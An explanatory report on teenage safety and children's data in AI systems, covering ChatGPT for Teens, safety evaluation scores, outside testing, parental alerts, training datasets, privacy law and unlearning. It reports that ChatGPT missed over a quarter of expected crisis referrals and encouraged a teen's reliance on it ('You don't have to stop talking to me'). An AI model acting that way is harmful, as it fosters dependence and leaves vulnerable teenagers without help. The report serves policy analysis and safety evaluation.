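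Many of the new features are for schoolwork. In Study Mode, ChatGPT asks guiding questions and gives hints instead of handing over the answer. If a teenager seems to be using ChatGPT to avoid doing an assignment, they see a reminder to switch to Study Mode. Teenagers or their parents can also set Study Hours, when new chats start in that mode. OpenAI says its early evaluations of such tools showed promising gains in students' performance.

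Students can easily get round these features. Common Sense Media found that they can skip the tutoring with a "Show me the answer" option and leave Study Hours by deleting the "@study" prefix from a message. An easy way out is reasonable for a 17-year-old who has done the work and wants to check her answer. It makes less sense when a parent has set the hours, because the parent probably thinks of them as a rule.

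A parent can link their ChatGPT account to their teenager's, manage some settings and set Quiet Hours, during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. Quiet Hours should help a teenager who chats until two in the morning, but they could also block one who wants to ask for help at that hour, so the blocking screen ought to show a crisis number.

OpenAI can notify parents who link accounts if a conversation suggests that their child is at serious risk. It added notifications about eating disorders in August 2026 and says it limits what it shares. A setting that reduces sensitive content is on by default, and teenagers can't turn it off. Teenagers also get reminders to take breaks and warnings before they upload private images.

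According to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*, the company removes these protections and unlinks any parent's account once it decides that the user has turned 18. It notifies the user and any linked parent about a week beforehand. If the user is really 16, only she, not her parent, can correct the mistake, by verifying her age.

That seems backwards for a 16-year-old who wants the adult version, since a parent who knows her birthday can't contest the change, while she can but has a reason not to. OpenAI presumably doesn't want parents to keep control of their adult children's accounts by claiming that they are younger. It could prevent that and still let a parent contest the change, for example by freezing the transition until somebody provides proof of age.

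The larger limitation is that these controls do nothing for families who never link their accounts. Torney and Radesky say that parental controls on social media don't help most families because people don't understand or adopt them.

### OpenAI's published scores

OpenAI published its first evaluations of how its models treat under-18s on 6 August 2026. It built the tests from some of the hardest examples in real ChatGPT use, including attempts to trick the model. The table gives the percentage scores from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) for an earlier ChatGPT model and the two that replaced it, where 100% would mean that the model always kept to the teenage rules:

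| Topic | GPT-5.5 Instant (June) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age-restricted goods and dangerous activities | 72.5% | 86.5% | 85.7% |
| Sexual content | 96.2% | 97.1% | 98.4% |
| Eating disorders | 63.5% | 80.8% | 81.0% |
| Emotional reliance | 93.7% | 92.1% | 92.7% |
| Self-harm | 97.7% | 98.7% | 97.7% |
| Gore | 83.2% | 87.2% | 86.7% |

The new models still broke the rules in about one in five of the eating disorder tests. OpenAI chose difficult cases, so ordinary conversations about food may go wrong less often. The company also says it runs its tests of disallowed content on the model alone, without ChatGPT's extra filters.

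It is hard to tell how much the models improved. OpenAI says it found no statistically significant differences from the GPT-5.5 versions. If that includes the rise from 63.5% to 80.8% on eating disorders, the test must be small, and a simple calculation suggests no more than about 50 independent examples per model. Emotional reliance, which OpenAI promised to discourage at the August launch, was the only topic on which both new models scored slightly lower.

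These tests also don't capture how a model behaves over a long conversation. OpenAI has a separate test for that, in which a simulated user spends many turns trying to draw out bad replies about self-harm. It covers users of all ages. GPT-5.6 Sol kept to the rules in 90.1% of its replies, compared with 96.7% for the June model, a drop OpenAI calls statistically significant. The company saw no matching increase in bad replies when it tried the new model with real users.

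OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports higher scores for GPT-6 Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on all six topics for under-18s, with the largest gains on eating disorders and on age-restricted goods and dangerous activities. OpenAI attributes the improvement to building its rules for teenagers into the model's later training. Outside tests would still be useful, because OpenAI writes the rules, chooses the examples and grades the answers.

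### What outside testers found

In an early outside test, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as 13-year-olds and asked ChatGPT about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs. They judged more than half of 1,200 responses harmful (*Fake Friend*, 2025). The test took place before OpenAI introduced parental controls or its principles for under-18s, so it is best read as a baseline.

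Common Sense Media ran the main test of ChatGPT for Teens. Its researchers ran a set of prompts on teenage accounts in July and early August 2026 and repeated them after the launch on 18 August, more than 4,000 in all. They posed as teenagers with problems including suicidal thoughts, psychosis, mania and eating disorders, and also tried to start role-play.

Some protections worked. ChatGPT refused explicit sexual role-play, and Tom Siegel, who led the team, told NPR that its answers in a crisis were generally shorter and better in substance. The chatbot also refused to give weight-loss instructions without first being told the teenager's weight. This is a weak safeguard, because a girl with anorexia could enter a higher weight.

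After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals the testers thought it should have made. It also scored below their 95% minimum on three of five severe harms. Siegel's team still found it too much like a friend. When a tester wrote that her other friends thought she talked to it too much, its reply included "You don't have to stop talking to me."

Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18 and asked OpenAI to keep teenagers off it until it is safe. The failures are serious, but the evidence doesn't establish that teenagers would be better off without ChatGPT. The testers measured how often it fell short of a standard without examining what teenagers in distress would do if they couldn't use it. Some teenagers would look for help in worse places.

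The testers also found that some protections got worse after the launch. They call the launch a natural experiment, but OpenAI had replaced ChatGPT's default model on 6 August, around the end of the first round of tests. Much of the difference between the two rounds could therefore come from the new model rather than the teenage features. The new model also did worse on OpenAI's own long-conversation test on self-harm, which supports this explanation.

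OpenAI reports 98.7% on self-harm while Common Sense Media found many missed referrals, probably because the two measure different failures. A reply that sympathises with a suicidal boy but never mentions a crisis line might contain nothing that OpenAI forbids, but it still leaves him without help.

### Why nobody got an alert

The alerts to parents were the most disputed. The researchers linked more than a dozen new teenage accounts to parents' accounts, then wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating, but received no alerts. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics, and the researchers concluded that the system depends more on an account's history than on how serious a message is.

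OpenAI disputes this. It told ABC News (*Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised*, 2026) that most of the testing may have started and finished before the parental controls took effect, which takes several hours after the accounts are linked. Siegel replied that several accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so it is less likely to have been trying to embarrass the company.

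OpenAI's objection could explain many of the missing alerts, but not those from the older accounts. The testers could check this explanation by linking new accounts, waiting two days and repeating the conversations. Even if OpenAI is right, a delay of several hours matters, because a mother who links the accounts after a frightening evening would reasonably expect alerts to work that night.

A system may be designed to wait for more evidence before alerting parents in order to avoid false alarms. Suppose that 1,000,000 teenagers have linked accounts and 1,000 of them are in serious danger in a given week. If the system catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest, parents get 900 correct alerts and about 5,000 false ones. These figures are invented, but the problem is the same as with age prediction. Waiting for weeks of worrying messages would reduce false alerts, but the system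 would miss a teenager who first mentions suicide on the night she plans to act.

A better way to reduce false alarms is to have a trained person read the flagged conversation quickly. This costs money and lets a stranger read what the teenager wrote, but it invades privacy less than sending thousands of mistaken alerts to parents.

### A hard case: contraception, self-harm and a frightening father

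Suppose a service has good reason to think that a user is about 15, and she asks which contraceptives work best. The chatbot should answer about as fully as a good school nurse would. It can compare the methods, mention that condoms also protect against infections, and explain that emergency contraception works better the sooner she takes it. It should also help her find a clinic and find out whether a parent would have to know, since the rules vary from place to place.

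None of this requires sexually explicit content, so a limit on such content is no reason to refuse. The chatbot might also ask whether anyone is pressuring her, because a 15-year-old's partner could be much older. It shouldn't alert her parents, because her question is sensible and an alert would discourage her from asking another.

If she then writes that she has been hurting herself, the chatbot should leave contraception for later and ask whether she is injured now and whether she is thinking about killing herself. It should give her a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States, and offer to help her work out what to say when she calls. It shouldn't discuss methods or end the conversation with a phone number and an apology.

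Finally she writes that her father would kill her if he found out. Teenagers say this about bad grades, but she may mean that he hits her. The chatbot should ask what she is afraid would happen. Until it knows, it shouldn't tell her to talk to her parents. OpenAI trains its models to point teenagers towards parents, caregivers, teachers, counsellors or other trusted people, and here the model should suggest someone on that list other than a parent.

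Whether to alert a parent depends on how urgent the danger is and whether the parent is part of it:

| What she has disclosed | What the chatbot should do | Should a parent get an alert? |
|---|---|---|
| A question about contraception | Answer it | No |
| Past self-harm, with no injury or plan now | Encourage her to tell an adult she trusts, and help her do it | Usually not, unless it gets worse |
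| A plan to kill herself tonight, at home with parents she trusts | Urge her to call a crisis line or emergency services | Yes, at once |
| The same plan, and a father who hits her | The same, and ask whether another safe adult is nearby | Not her father; a trained person should contact another safe adult or emergency services |

The second row is the most debatable. Some parents would want to know about any self-harm, and self-harm can get worse quickly. But an automatic alert about something she did last month takes away her chance to tell her parents herself, and she may never confide in anyone again.

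The last row is the hardest to put into practice, because the company may have contact details only for the father. HealthDay's *OpenAI launches teen safe ChatGPT with parental controls* (2025) reports that OpenAI's plans for the teenage version allowed for involving the police in rare cases. A police visit can be frightening and go badly, so it is a last resort when a life is in danger and no safe adult can help. California's new law makes an exception to its crisis alerts for dangerous parents, but a company can apply that exception only if its system detects what she wrote about her father.

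### If the guess about her age is wrong

Most of a good answer doesn't depend on whether the user is 15. A 23-year-old who asked the same questions would need the same facts about contraception, the same direct questions about self-harm and the same crisis line. For the older user, the chatbot might suggest a friend or a doctor instead of a school counsellor, and it shouldn't tell her she is a teenager.

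Alerts to parents can go wrong when the service has the user's age wrong. If the user is 19 and her account is still linked to that of her father, whom she fears, an alert would reveal an adult's health information to him. If she is 15 and the service takes her for an adult, no parent gets an alert even when one is needed. But if she mentions during the conversation that she is 15, the chatbot should apply the rules for minors from then on, whatever birth date she gave when she signed up.

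A girl who asks a chatbot about contraception might be 12. The chatbot should still answer her, but a 12-year-old who needs contraception may well be the victim of abuse, so the chatbot should also ask whether she is safe and whether someone is making her do things she doesn't want to do, and direct her to a child protection helpline.

A wrong age estimate does little harm if the chatbot still gives a good answer. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* asks how parents, regulators or teenagers can contest a wrong classification. An appeal can't undo an alert that a parent has already read, so a company should have strong evidence of a user's age before sending one.

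### What a parent should be able to see

Parents have good reasons to want to know. They know their child's history, can take her to a doctor tonight, and have to live with the result if nobody tells them. The American Psychological Association, whose comments OpenAI sought on its principles, thinks trusted adults should thoroughly supervise young people's use of AI and discuss it with them.

Teenagers also have good reasons for wanting privacy. If a teenager expects her mother to read every conversation, she won't ask about contraception or mention self-harm, so her mother would learn less from the conversations even though she sees more of them. Giving parents full transcripts could be dangerous for a gay teenager in a hostile home.

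The law gives parents the most access when children are youngest. In the United States, COPPA lets the parents of a child under 13 review and delete the data a service has collected about her (Addae, Rogachova and colleagues, 2026, *A Privacy by Design Framework for Large Language Model-Based Applications for Children*). Under Canada's federal privacy law, consent depends on whether the young person is mature enough to understand what she is agreeing to, not on a fixed age. This is fairer to individuals, but maturity is hard for a chatbot company to assess.

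The notifications in ChatGPT for Teens are a reasonable compromise for most teenagers, if OpenAI can make them work. Parents don't get a running record of what their child writes, and they hear from OpenAI only when something seems seriously wrong. A 13-year-old probably needs more supervision than that and a 17-year-old perhaps less, but the teenage version treats them the same.

A teenager should also know about the alerts before she confides in the chatbot. Doctors and school counsellors often explain at the first meeting what they will keep private and when they would have to tell someone. The welcome screens in ChatGPT for Teens could likewise explain in two sentences when OpenAI would contact a linked parent and how much it would tell them. Some teenagers would then hold back, including a few who are in danger. But a girl who believes a conversation is private until her father receives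 a message about it is unlikely to trust the next person who offers to help.

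## How do children's data get into AI training sets, and when is that lawful?

Children's data gets into AI training sets in two ways. Crawlers copy some of it from the web, often after an adult has posted it. The rest comes from people using AI services, including minors who chat with them and adults who mention their children.

### From a family blog to a training set

Suppose an aunt posts a photo of her niece's sixth birthday on a blog that a few relatives read, with the girl's name and town in the caption. The photo could end up in an image model through the steps that Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, describe for one large dataset:

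1. Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives much of the web, copies the blog page.
2. The makers of a dataset extract the photo's web address and the text attached to it, along with billions of others, and download the images.
3. They remove duplicates and anything that their filters recognise as sexual or offensive.
4. They publish a table of addresses and captions, without the images.
5. A developer runs a program that downloads each image from its address, then trains a model on the images and captions.

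Nobody asks the girl or her aunt for permission. If the aunt deletes the post, later downloads will fail, but developers who already have the photo keep it. The aunt couldn't have foreseen any of this if she posted the photo in 2015, years before image generators became popular.

The problem is older than generative AI. *Large image datasets* (2020), a critique of the ImageNet collection, found pictures of infants and children in 30 of its categories. Some were categories where children would be expected, such as "crib" and "bib", but others were unrelated to children, such as "screwdriver" and "plastic bag". A developer who searched only the labels for words about children would have missed the pictures in the unrelated categories.

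### What Human Rights Watch found in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is a list of 5.85 billion images and captions published by LAION, a German non-profit. Developers used parts of it to train popular image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney. In June 2024 the campaign group Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photos of Brazilian minors in the list, and many of the children were easy to identify. A month later it reported another 190, of Australian minors. One shows two boys in front of a mural, with a caption that gives their full names, their ages (3 and 4) and their preschool in Perth.

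Children's photos can end up in training sets even when their parents haven't been careless. Schools had uploaded some of the Australian photos, and photographers hired by families had uploaded others. One image came from a YouTube video that its maker had set to "unlisted" so that it wouldn't appear in searches.

Human Rights Watch reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset for each country and found 190 photos of Australian minors. The group is surely right that this is an undercount, but its figures aren't enough to estimate the total, because it doesn't say how it chose the entries. If it chose them at random, multiplying by a million would give at least 190 million photos, or more than 30 for every minor in Australia. If it searched for likely captions or places, which seems probable, its sample contained a far higher proportion of photos of Australian children than the dataset as a whole.

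LAION confirmed the finding and promised to remove the photos, but said that children and their guardians were responsible for taking photos off the public web, which it called the best protection. That is poor advice for the two boys in Perth, whose families may not control the website and had no way of knowing about the dataset. More seriously, Stanford researchers reported in December 2023 that they had found child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, and LAION took the dataset offline, as Hong and colleagues recount.

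### What a random sample showed

DataComp CommonPool, released in 2023 as a successor to LAION-5B, lists 12.8 billion images with captions. Its makers meant it for research, but its licence doesn't prohibit commercial use. Hong and colleagues audited a random 0.1% of it, about 12.8 million entries, so their counts can be multiplied by 1,000 to estimate totals for the full dataset.

AI training sets have included children's passports and birth certificates, and a photo of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. These images often came from news articles or blogs. The parents may well have agreed to publication, but that doesn't mean they agreed to AI training.

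CommonPool's makers did try to protect people's privacy. They ran software that finds faces, and the standard download program blurs every face it found. To test this, Hong and colleagues ran a second face detector, from Amazon, on 100,000 random images and looked through the 1,445 in which only Amazon's software had found a face. The results were:

| | In 100,000 images | Scaled up to all of CommonPool |
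|---|---|---|
| Images with a real human face that the blurring missed | 854 | 100 to 119 million |
| Of these, images that clearly show a child under 13 | 48 | About 6 million |

The figure of 6 million is a rough extension of their method, and the true number could plausibly be from 4.5 to 8 million. The estimate leaves out teenagers, children whose age was unclear, and faces that both detectors missed.

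On average, the faces the software missed were smaller, darker and, according to Amazon's age estimates, younger than the ones it caught. Most were under 400 square pixels, so many of these children would be hard to recognise from the picture alone. But blurring a face doesn't remove a name from the caption, and anyone who downloads the dataset can turn the blurring off.

More basically, the filters left children in because none of them checked for children. They checked for faces or for sexual or offensive material, and a birthday photo with a name and a town in the caption easily passes the second kind of filter.

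### When minors' conversations become training data

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, compared the privacy policies of six American chatbot developers. All six appeared to train on users' chats by default, once Anthropic had switched from asking permission to letting users opt out. The table shows what the policies said about minors, mostly as of May 2025:

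| Company | Does it train on minors' chats? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | It doesn't accept users under 18 |
| Microsoft | Not if the user is signed in and under 18 |
| Google | For teenagers, only if they opt in |
| OpenAI | The policies didn't say |
| Meta | The policies didn't say |
| Amazon | The policies didn't say |

King and colleagues conclude that the last three probably train on teenagers' chats, because they allow teenage users and mention no exception for them. This inference is reasonable but weaker for Amazon, since the study is inconsistent about whether Amazon allows teenagers.

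A parent who links accounts with a teenager can decide whether OpenAI may use the teenager's conversations to improve its models, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*. This suggests that OpenAI trains on at least some of those conversations. In its August 2026 launch announcement for the teenage version, OpenAI mentioned "data controls" for parents but didn't say what the default is, which matters for teenagers with no linked parent.

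Google asks teenagers first, which is better than a default they have to find and switch off. A 14-year-old can consent to data processing in some European countries, so King and colleagues' objection that children can't legally consent is too sweeping. A stronger objection is that a teenager may agree without understanding what she is agreeing to. Addae and colleagues point out that European law requires privacy notices that a child can easily understand, but King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to work out what the company does with chats.

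Even the stricter policies depend on knowing who is a minor, so a service may train on the conversations of any minor it mistakes for an adult. Microsoft's exception doesn't cover a 15-year-old who gives her age as 19 or uses Copilot without signing in. Anthropic's ban keeps her chats out of its training data only if Anthropic identifies her as a minor.

Chats now include much more than text. Google and Microsoft said they may train on voice data and on images that users upload, and OpenAI said the same of images. Microsoft said it blurs faces and removes identifying details first. Human reviewers may also read chats. Google and OpenAI both warned users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but a 13-year-old who asks for advice about a rash is unlikely to have read the warning.

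Developers typically leave business customers' chats out of training unless the customer opts in, and a contract with a school would presumably work the same way. A student's chemistry question might therefore be left out of the training data if she asks it on her school account, but included if she asks it on her own account at home.

### What American law requires

COPPA protects children under 13. The FTC amended its COPPA rule in 2025 and gave most companies until April 2026 to comply. In its commentary on the amendments, the FTC said that disclosing a child's personal information to third parties "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" is not integral to a service. A company therefore needs a parent's separate consent to disclose the data for this purpose, in addition to consent to collect it.

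For example, COPPA applies from the start to a talking toy aimed at children, so its maker needs a parent's consent before it collects a six-year-old's personal information. The maker needs no second consent to send the child's recordings to an AI company only to generate the toy's replies, because that is part of making the toy work. If the AI company also trains its own models on the recordings, the parent has to agree to that separately, and the maker can't disable the toy if the parent refuses.

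The FTC's statement covers only disclosure to other companies. If the toy maker trains its own model, it discloses nothing, so it apparently needs only the general consent that parents give when they set up the toy. This gap is large because the biggest chatbot companies train their own models on their users' chats.

The amended rule also counts voiceprints and face templates as personal information and forbids companies from keeping children's data indefinitely. Data Protection Report's *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (2025) notes that the FTC left open whether the consent requirement covers data collected before the new rule, and what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent after training.

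COPPA mostly doesn't cover scraped photos, because it applies only to what a service collects from children themselves. State privacy laws don't help much either. California requires permission before a business sells the data of anyone under 16, but its law exempts much of the information people have made public. Oregon requires consent to process the data of a known child under 13, and Hong and colleagues argue that this applies even to details scraped from a public website. Their reading seems doubtful, because they also explain that Oregon's definition of personal data excludes publicly available information, so the consent rule wouldn't apply to a photo that counts as public.

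### When European law allows it

Take the 14-year-old whose school put a class photo on its public website when she was nine. The GDPR protects personal data even if it is public, so a developer needs a legal ground to train on that photo. Developers cannot in practice ask everyone in a scraped dataset for consent, so they usually rely on "legitimate interests", which lets a company use data without permission if it has a good enough reason.

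The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, explained how this ground applies to AI in December 2024. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024* (2024), a developer has to meet three conditions:

1. It has a legitimate interest, such as building a useful product.
2. It needs to process the data to pursue that interest.
3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh its own.

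Children's interests get extra weight in the third condition. Under the GDPR, people's interests may override a company's "in particular where the data subject is a child". Recital 38, part of the law's preamble, says children "merit specific protection" because they may be less aware of the risks. The GDPR doesn't forbid the use of children's data or list it among its specially sensitive types of data, such as health and religion. Hong and colleagues include it in that list at one point, but say elsewhere that it isn't there.

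The first condition is easy to meet for the class photo, but the second is harder. CommonPool's makers found that models trained on blurred faces did about as well on their tests as models trained on unblurred faces, so a developer of a general image model would struggle to show that it needs her face. The developer has even less need for the name of her school.

For the third condition, the EDPB puts a lot of weight on what people can reasonably expect and on what the developer does to reduce harm, according to the law firm CMS's *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*. A nine-year-old whose photo is on a school website could expect other families to see it, but would hardly expect a company to copy it to train AI. IAPP's *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models* reports that the board considers indiscriminate mass scraping unreasonable but accepts that selective collection can be justified.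 Developers are also supposed to exclude data that could harm vulnerable people, such as a caption naming the school of a girl whose mother has fled a violent partner.

A developer would therefore have a fairly good case if it blurred faces, removed names and skipped school websites, but probably not if it took the photo and caption as they were. The opinion guides national regulators but doesn't decide any particular case, and they may weigh the same facts differently.

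The girl also has a right to object whenever a company relies on legitimate interests, but she almost certainly doesn't know that her photo is in the dataset.

### Brazil's order against Meta

In July 2024, Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train generative AI, with a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of non-compliance. Meta had changed its privacy policy to allow training on public posts and photos, citing legitimate interests as its legal basis. The ANPD objected to that basis, to how hard it was for users to opt out, and to the use of minors' data without proper safeguards.

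The ANPD lifted the ban at the end of August, after Meta agreed to inform users better, make it easier to object and, for the time being, leave out data from minors' accounts. The order shows that a regulator can act within weeks when the company is large, has a local office and announces its plans. Using the same power against an unknown developer that had downloaded LAION-5B would be much harder.

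Excluding minors' accounts from training data also fails to exclude most photos of young children, because their parents post them. In September 2024, Meta told an Australian Senate inquiry that it didn't train on the accounts of under-18s, but acknowledged that it did use public photos of children on their parents' accounts.

### Finding children in order to leave them out

A developer that wants to exclude children's photos first has to find them among billions of others. Kireev, Meier and colleagues (2025), in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*, built a test for this from 10,000 captioned web images of people. Two of the researchers labelled each image by hand according to whether anyone in it looked under 18, and about 17% did. Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material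 Generation*, then tried more than 20 detection methods on the same images. These are some of the results from both studies:

| Method | Images of children found | Other images wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the caption | 45.9% | 3.3% |
| Amazon's software estimates age from faces | 64.1% | 5.1% |
| Both of these together | 75.3% | 8.2% |
| A model looks at the image and answers whether it shows a child | 87.9% | 10.9% |
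| A similar model also reads the caption, plus a long list of words for children | 93.9% | 35.0% |

Face scanning misses children who are turned away or partly hidden. Captions often don't mention the children. One, for example, describes a dead whale on a beach but not the child in the picture.

The last method in the table finds the most children, but nearly two-thirds of the images it removes show no child. In a million images like these, about 169,000 would show a child. The method would find around 159,000 of them and miss 10,000, and it would also remove about 291,000 images with no child in them. The method above it misses twice as many children but wrongly removes less than a third as many images.

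Protecting privacy may not require removing as many images. Creţu and colleagues studied whether removing children from training data could stop people from using image models to create abuse material, so they also counted drawings and partly visible bodies. Caetano, dos Santos and colleagues (2025), in *Neglected Risks*, designed a filter specifically for privacy. One version ignores cartoons and children whose faces aren't visible, on the grounds that nobody could identify them. This makes filtering easier, but it misses children who can be identified from the caption, such as a boy photographed from behind whose full name and preschool are given in the text.

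The largest developers could easily afford to check their training images, so cost is a weak excuse for not doing it, although a university team probably couldn't afford it. Creţu and colleagues calculate that their best method would need about ten years to check two billion images one after another, but the work can be split across many chips. They checked 34 million images in nine days with eight high-end chips. At that rate, a company with 1,000 such chips could check all of LAION-5B in under two weeks.

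A more serious objection is that the filter has to examine everyone to find the children. With face-based methods, software estimates the age of every person in the dataset, none of whom agreed to it. A developer that uses an outside service such as Amazon's also sends the photos to another company. The filter then produces a list of images that probably show children, which would be dangerous if misused. A safeguard in CommonPool creates a similar risk. The dataset includes the position of every detected face so that users can blur them, but anyone can use the same information to extract the faces.

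For most image models, a developer could avoid much of this by blurring all faces and deleting all names, whatever the person's age. The blurring would still miss some faces, as it did in CommonPool, but the developer wouldn't have to decide whether a girl in a photo is 17 or 18, a distinction that age estimation makes poorly.

Chats raise a similar difficulty, because a company that leaves out accounts it believes belong to minors may still train on information about children. If a mother uses her own account to ask a chatbot about her son's autism diagnosis, the conversation may include his name, school and medical history, and checking her age will not keep those details out of the training data. Removing personal details from everyone's chats, as Microsoft says it does, would protect him better, but someone who knows the family may still recognise him from the rest of the story.

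## Can a child's data be removed after a model has been trained on them?

A developer can remove a child's photo from a dataset, but nobody has a reliable way to remove it from a large model already trained on it. In 2024 LAION, the non-profit behind the LAION-5B dataset, removed photos of 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children that Human Rights Watch had found in a tiny part of the dataset. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the photos were gone from the new release, according to its *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse*, but models trained on the old release "cannot forget the now removed images".

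720 is the number of children. Human Rights Watch had earlier reported 360 photos, so many of the photos presumably show more than one child. Human Rights Watch told a UN committee that LAION acknowledged the Brazilian photos on 1 June 2024 but hadn't confirmed their removal by 16 August. That is slow, because removing them means deleting a few hundred rows from a table.

The birthday photo that an aunt posted on a family blog, with her six-year-old niece's name and town in the caption, may now exist in six places:

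1. the blog page
2. the dataset's published index of web addresses and captions
3. copies that developers have downloaded
4. the weights of a model, which are the numbers that training adjusts
5. other models that people have built from that one
6. the pictures or text that any of these models produce.

Different people control these, so the girl's parents may have to make several requests, some to companies they have never heard of.

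### The page, the index and the copies

The family needs the aunt to delete her post and LAION to delete the row. If only the post is deleted, later downloads of the photo will fail, but the caption stays in the index. Deleting only the row removes the caption but leaves the photo on the blog for the next crawler to find.

LAION has tended to refer people to the websites that host the images. Hong and colleagues report that when someone found their own medical records in LAION-5B, a member of LAION replied that the hosting site was responsible, because the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". LAION does not host the image files, but it did publish their web addresses and captions.

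A school that wants to keep its class photo online can tag the image with an instruction for crawlers not to collect it. The standard program for downloading CommonPool, the larger successor to LAION-5B, follows these tags but ignores a website's current site-wide instructions. A school that has barred AI crawlers from its entire site may therefore wrongly think its photos are safe.

Removing a photo from one index does not remove it from others. CommonPool comes from the same web archive as LAION-5B and overlaps with it substantially, so a photo that LAION removed may still be in CommonPool. The platform that distributes CommonPool offers a tool for finding and removing personal information, but parents can use the tool only if they know the dataset exists. LAION's search tool has gone offline.

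The copies are the hardest of these to reach. By the time Hong and colleagues wrote their paper, people had downloaded CommonPool and its smaller versions 2.2 million times, including half a million times in October 2024. Many of those were probably repeat downloads, but nobody could trace them all. A developer could compare its copy with each new index and delete whatever is no longer listed, but it would have to choose to do this.

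### What a model keeps of a photo

During training, each batch of images changes a model's weights slightly, so no particular weight corresponds to the girl's photo. Stable Diffusion's weights fill a few gigabytes, and its developers trained it on around two billion images. That is about two bytes per image, far too few to store them all.

Models do memorise some examples, though, storing them closely enough to reproduce them. Researchers measure this by trying to extract the examples:

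1. They choose examples from the training data, often ones that appear there many times.
2. They give the model the caption, or the opening words of a text, and collect a large number of outputs.
3. A program calculates how far each output is from the original.
4. If the distance is below a set threshold, the example counts as extracted.

Human Rights Watch cites the best-known test of this kind, by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2023. They took the captions of 350,000 images that appeared especially often in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They recovered near-copies of about 100 training images, or roughly one in 3,500, even though they had picked the images the model was most likely to have memorised.

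Models trained on LAION's dataset can reproduce personal data verbatim. LAION disputed this, but the images Carlini's team recovered included photos of people. Hong and colleagues also mention researchers who recovered training images from Stable Diffusion without the captions, and others who extracted personal information from ChatGPT. But LAION is probably right about most photos that appeared once, on a blog few people read. The girl would be at more risk if a local newspaper had printed her photo and other sites had copied it.

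Extraction tests can only show the minimum a model has memorised, because a better prompt might recover more. They also can't detect what a model has learned from a photo it can't reproduce. "Removing" a child's photo could therefore mean that the model can no longer reproduce it, or that the model behaves as if it had never been trained on it. The child's parents mainly need the first, while a regulator that wants to stop a company from profiting from unlawful data needs the second.

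Neither kind of removal would protect her from deepfakes. Human Rights Watch notes that people can make a convincing fake of a child from a single image. They can supply that image themselves, and the model has learned to depict children from millions of other photos.

### Retraining without her

The only certain way to remove the photo's influence is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Retraining takes a lot of time and money, as *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* (2022) notes, and the largest models need months on thousands of chips. The developer also needs to have kept the rest of the training data. *Unlearning's Blind Spots* (2025) points out that rules requiring developers to dispose of training data, which are meant to protect privacy, can prevent retraining.

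Retraining a large model for every deletion request would be impractical. But large developers replace their models often, and they can easily leave a child's photo out of the next one if they keep a list of deletions and apply it. The old model would still be shaped by the photo until the company retired it. If the company had published the weights, other people could go on using them indefinitely.

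Even retraining removes only the examples the developer deletes. If the girl's cousin posted another picture of the same party, the new model would learn from that one.

### Sharded training

Sharded training makes retraining cheaper by preparing for deletions in advance. The standard method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. The developer splits the training data into shards, say 20 of equal size, and puts each example in only one of them.
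2. It trains a separate model on each shard.
3. It feeds in each shard a slice at a time, and saves a copy of the model after each slice.
4. When someone uses the system, all 20 models answer, and the system combines their answers, for example by majority vote.
5. To delete the girl's photo, the developer finds the shard that holds it, goes back to the copy saved just before the photo's slice, and retrains that one model from there.

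With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on at most 5% of the data. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. A given shard has a 19 in 20 chance of escaping one random deletion, so its chance of escaping 50 is (19/20)^50, or about 7.7%. Fifty deletions therefore affect about 92% of the shards, or 18.5 of the 20. For *S* shards and *k* random deletions, the formula is:

expected number of shards to retrain = *S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*k*)

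| Deletions handled together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of the data | Shards to retrain, out of 1,000 | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% | 10.0 | 1.0% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% | 48.8 | 4.9% |
| 360 | 20.0 | 100% | 302 | 30% |

The last row uses the number of photos that Human Rights Watch reported finding in LAION-5B. With 20 shards, deleting all the photos would mean retraining every model. Using a thousand shards would reduce the retraining, but each model would be trained on only a thousandth of the data and would be much worse.

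A developer could also put the data that people are most likely to want deleted, such as teenagers' chats, into one or two shards. Then even thousands of requests would affect only those shards. However, the developer would have to know which users are teenagers.

SISA suits systems that sort things into categories, because their models can vote on a label. Twenty chatbots could average their predictions for each next word, but if each were as large as the original, every answer would take 20 times as much computing. The saved copies also take up storage, an objection that *Algorithms that Approximate Data Removal* raises against several such methods. SISA can't help with a model that a company has already trained without it, which is the situation the girl's parents are most likely to face.

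### Adjusting the weights instead

Approximate unlearning changes a trained model's weights to undo what it learned from certain examples. In a common method for language models, the developer trains the model to do worse on a "forget set" of material to remove while still doing well on a "retain set" of material to keep.

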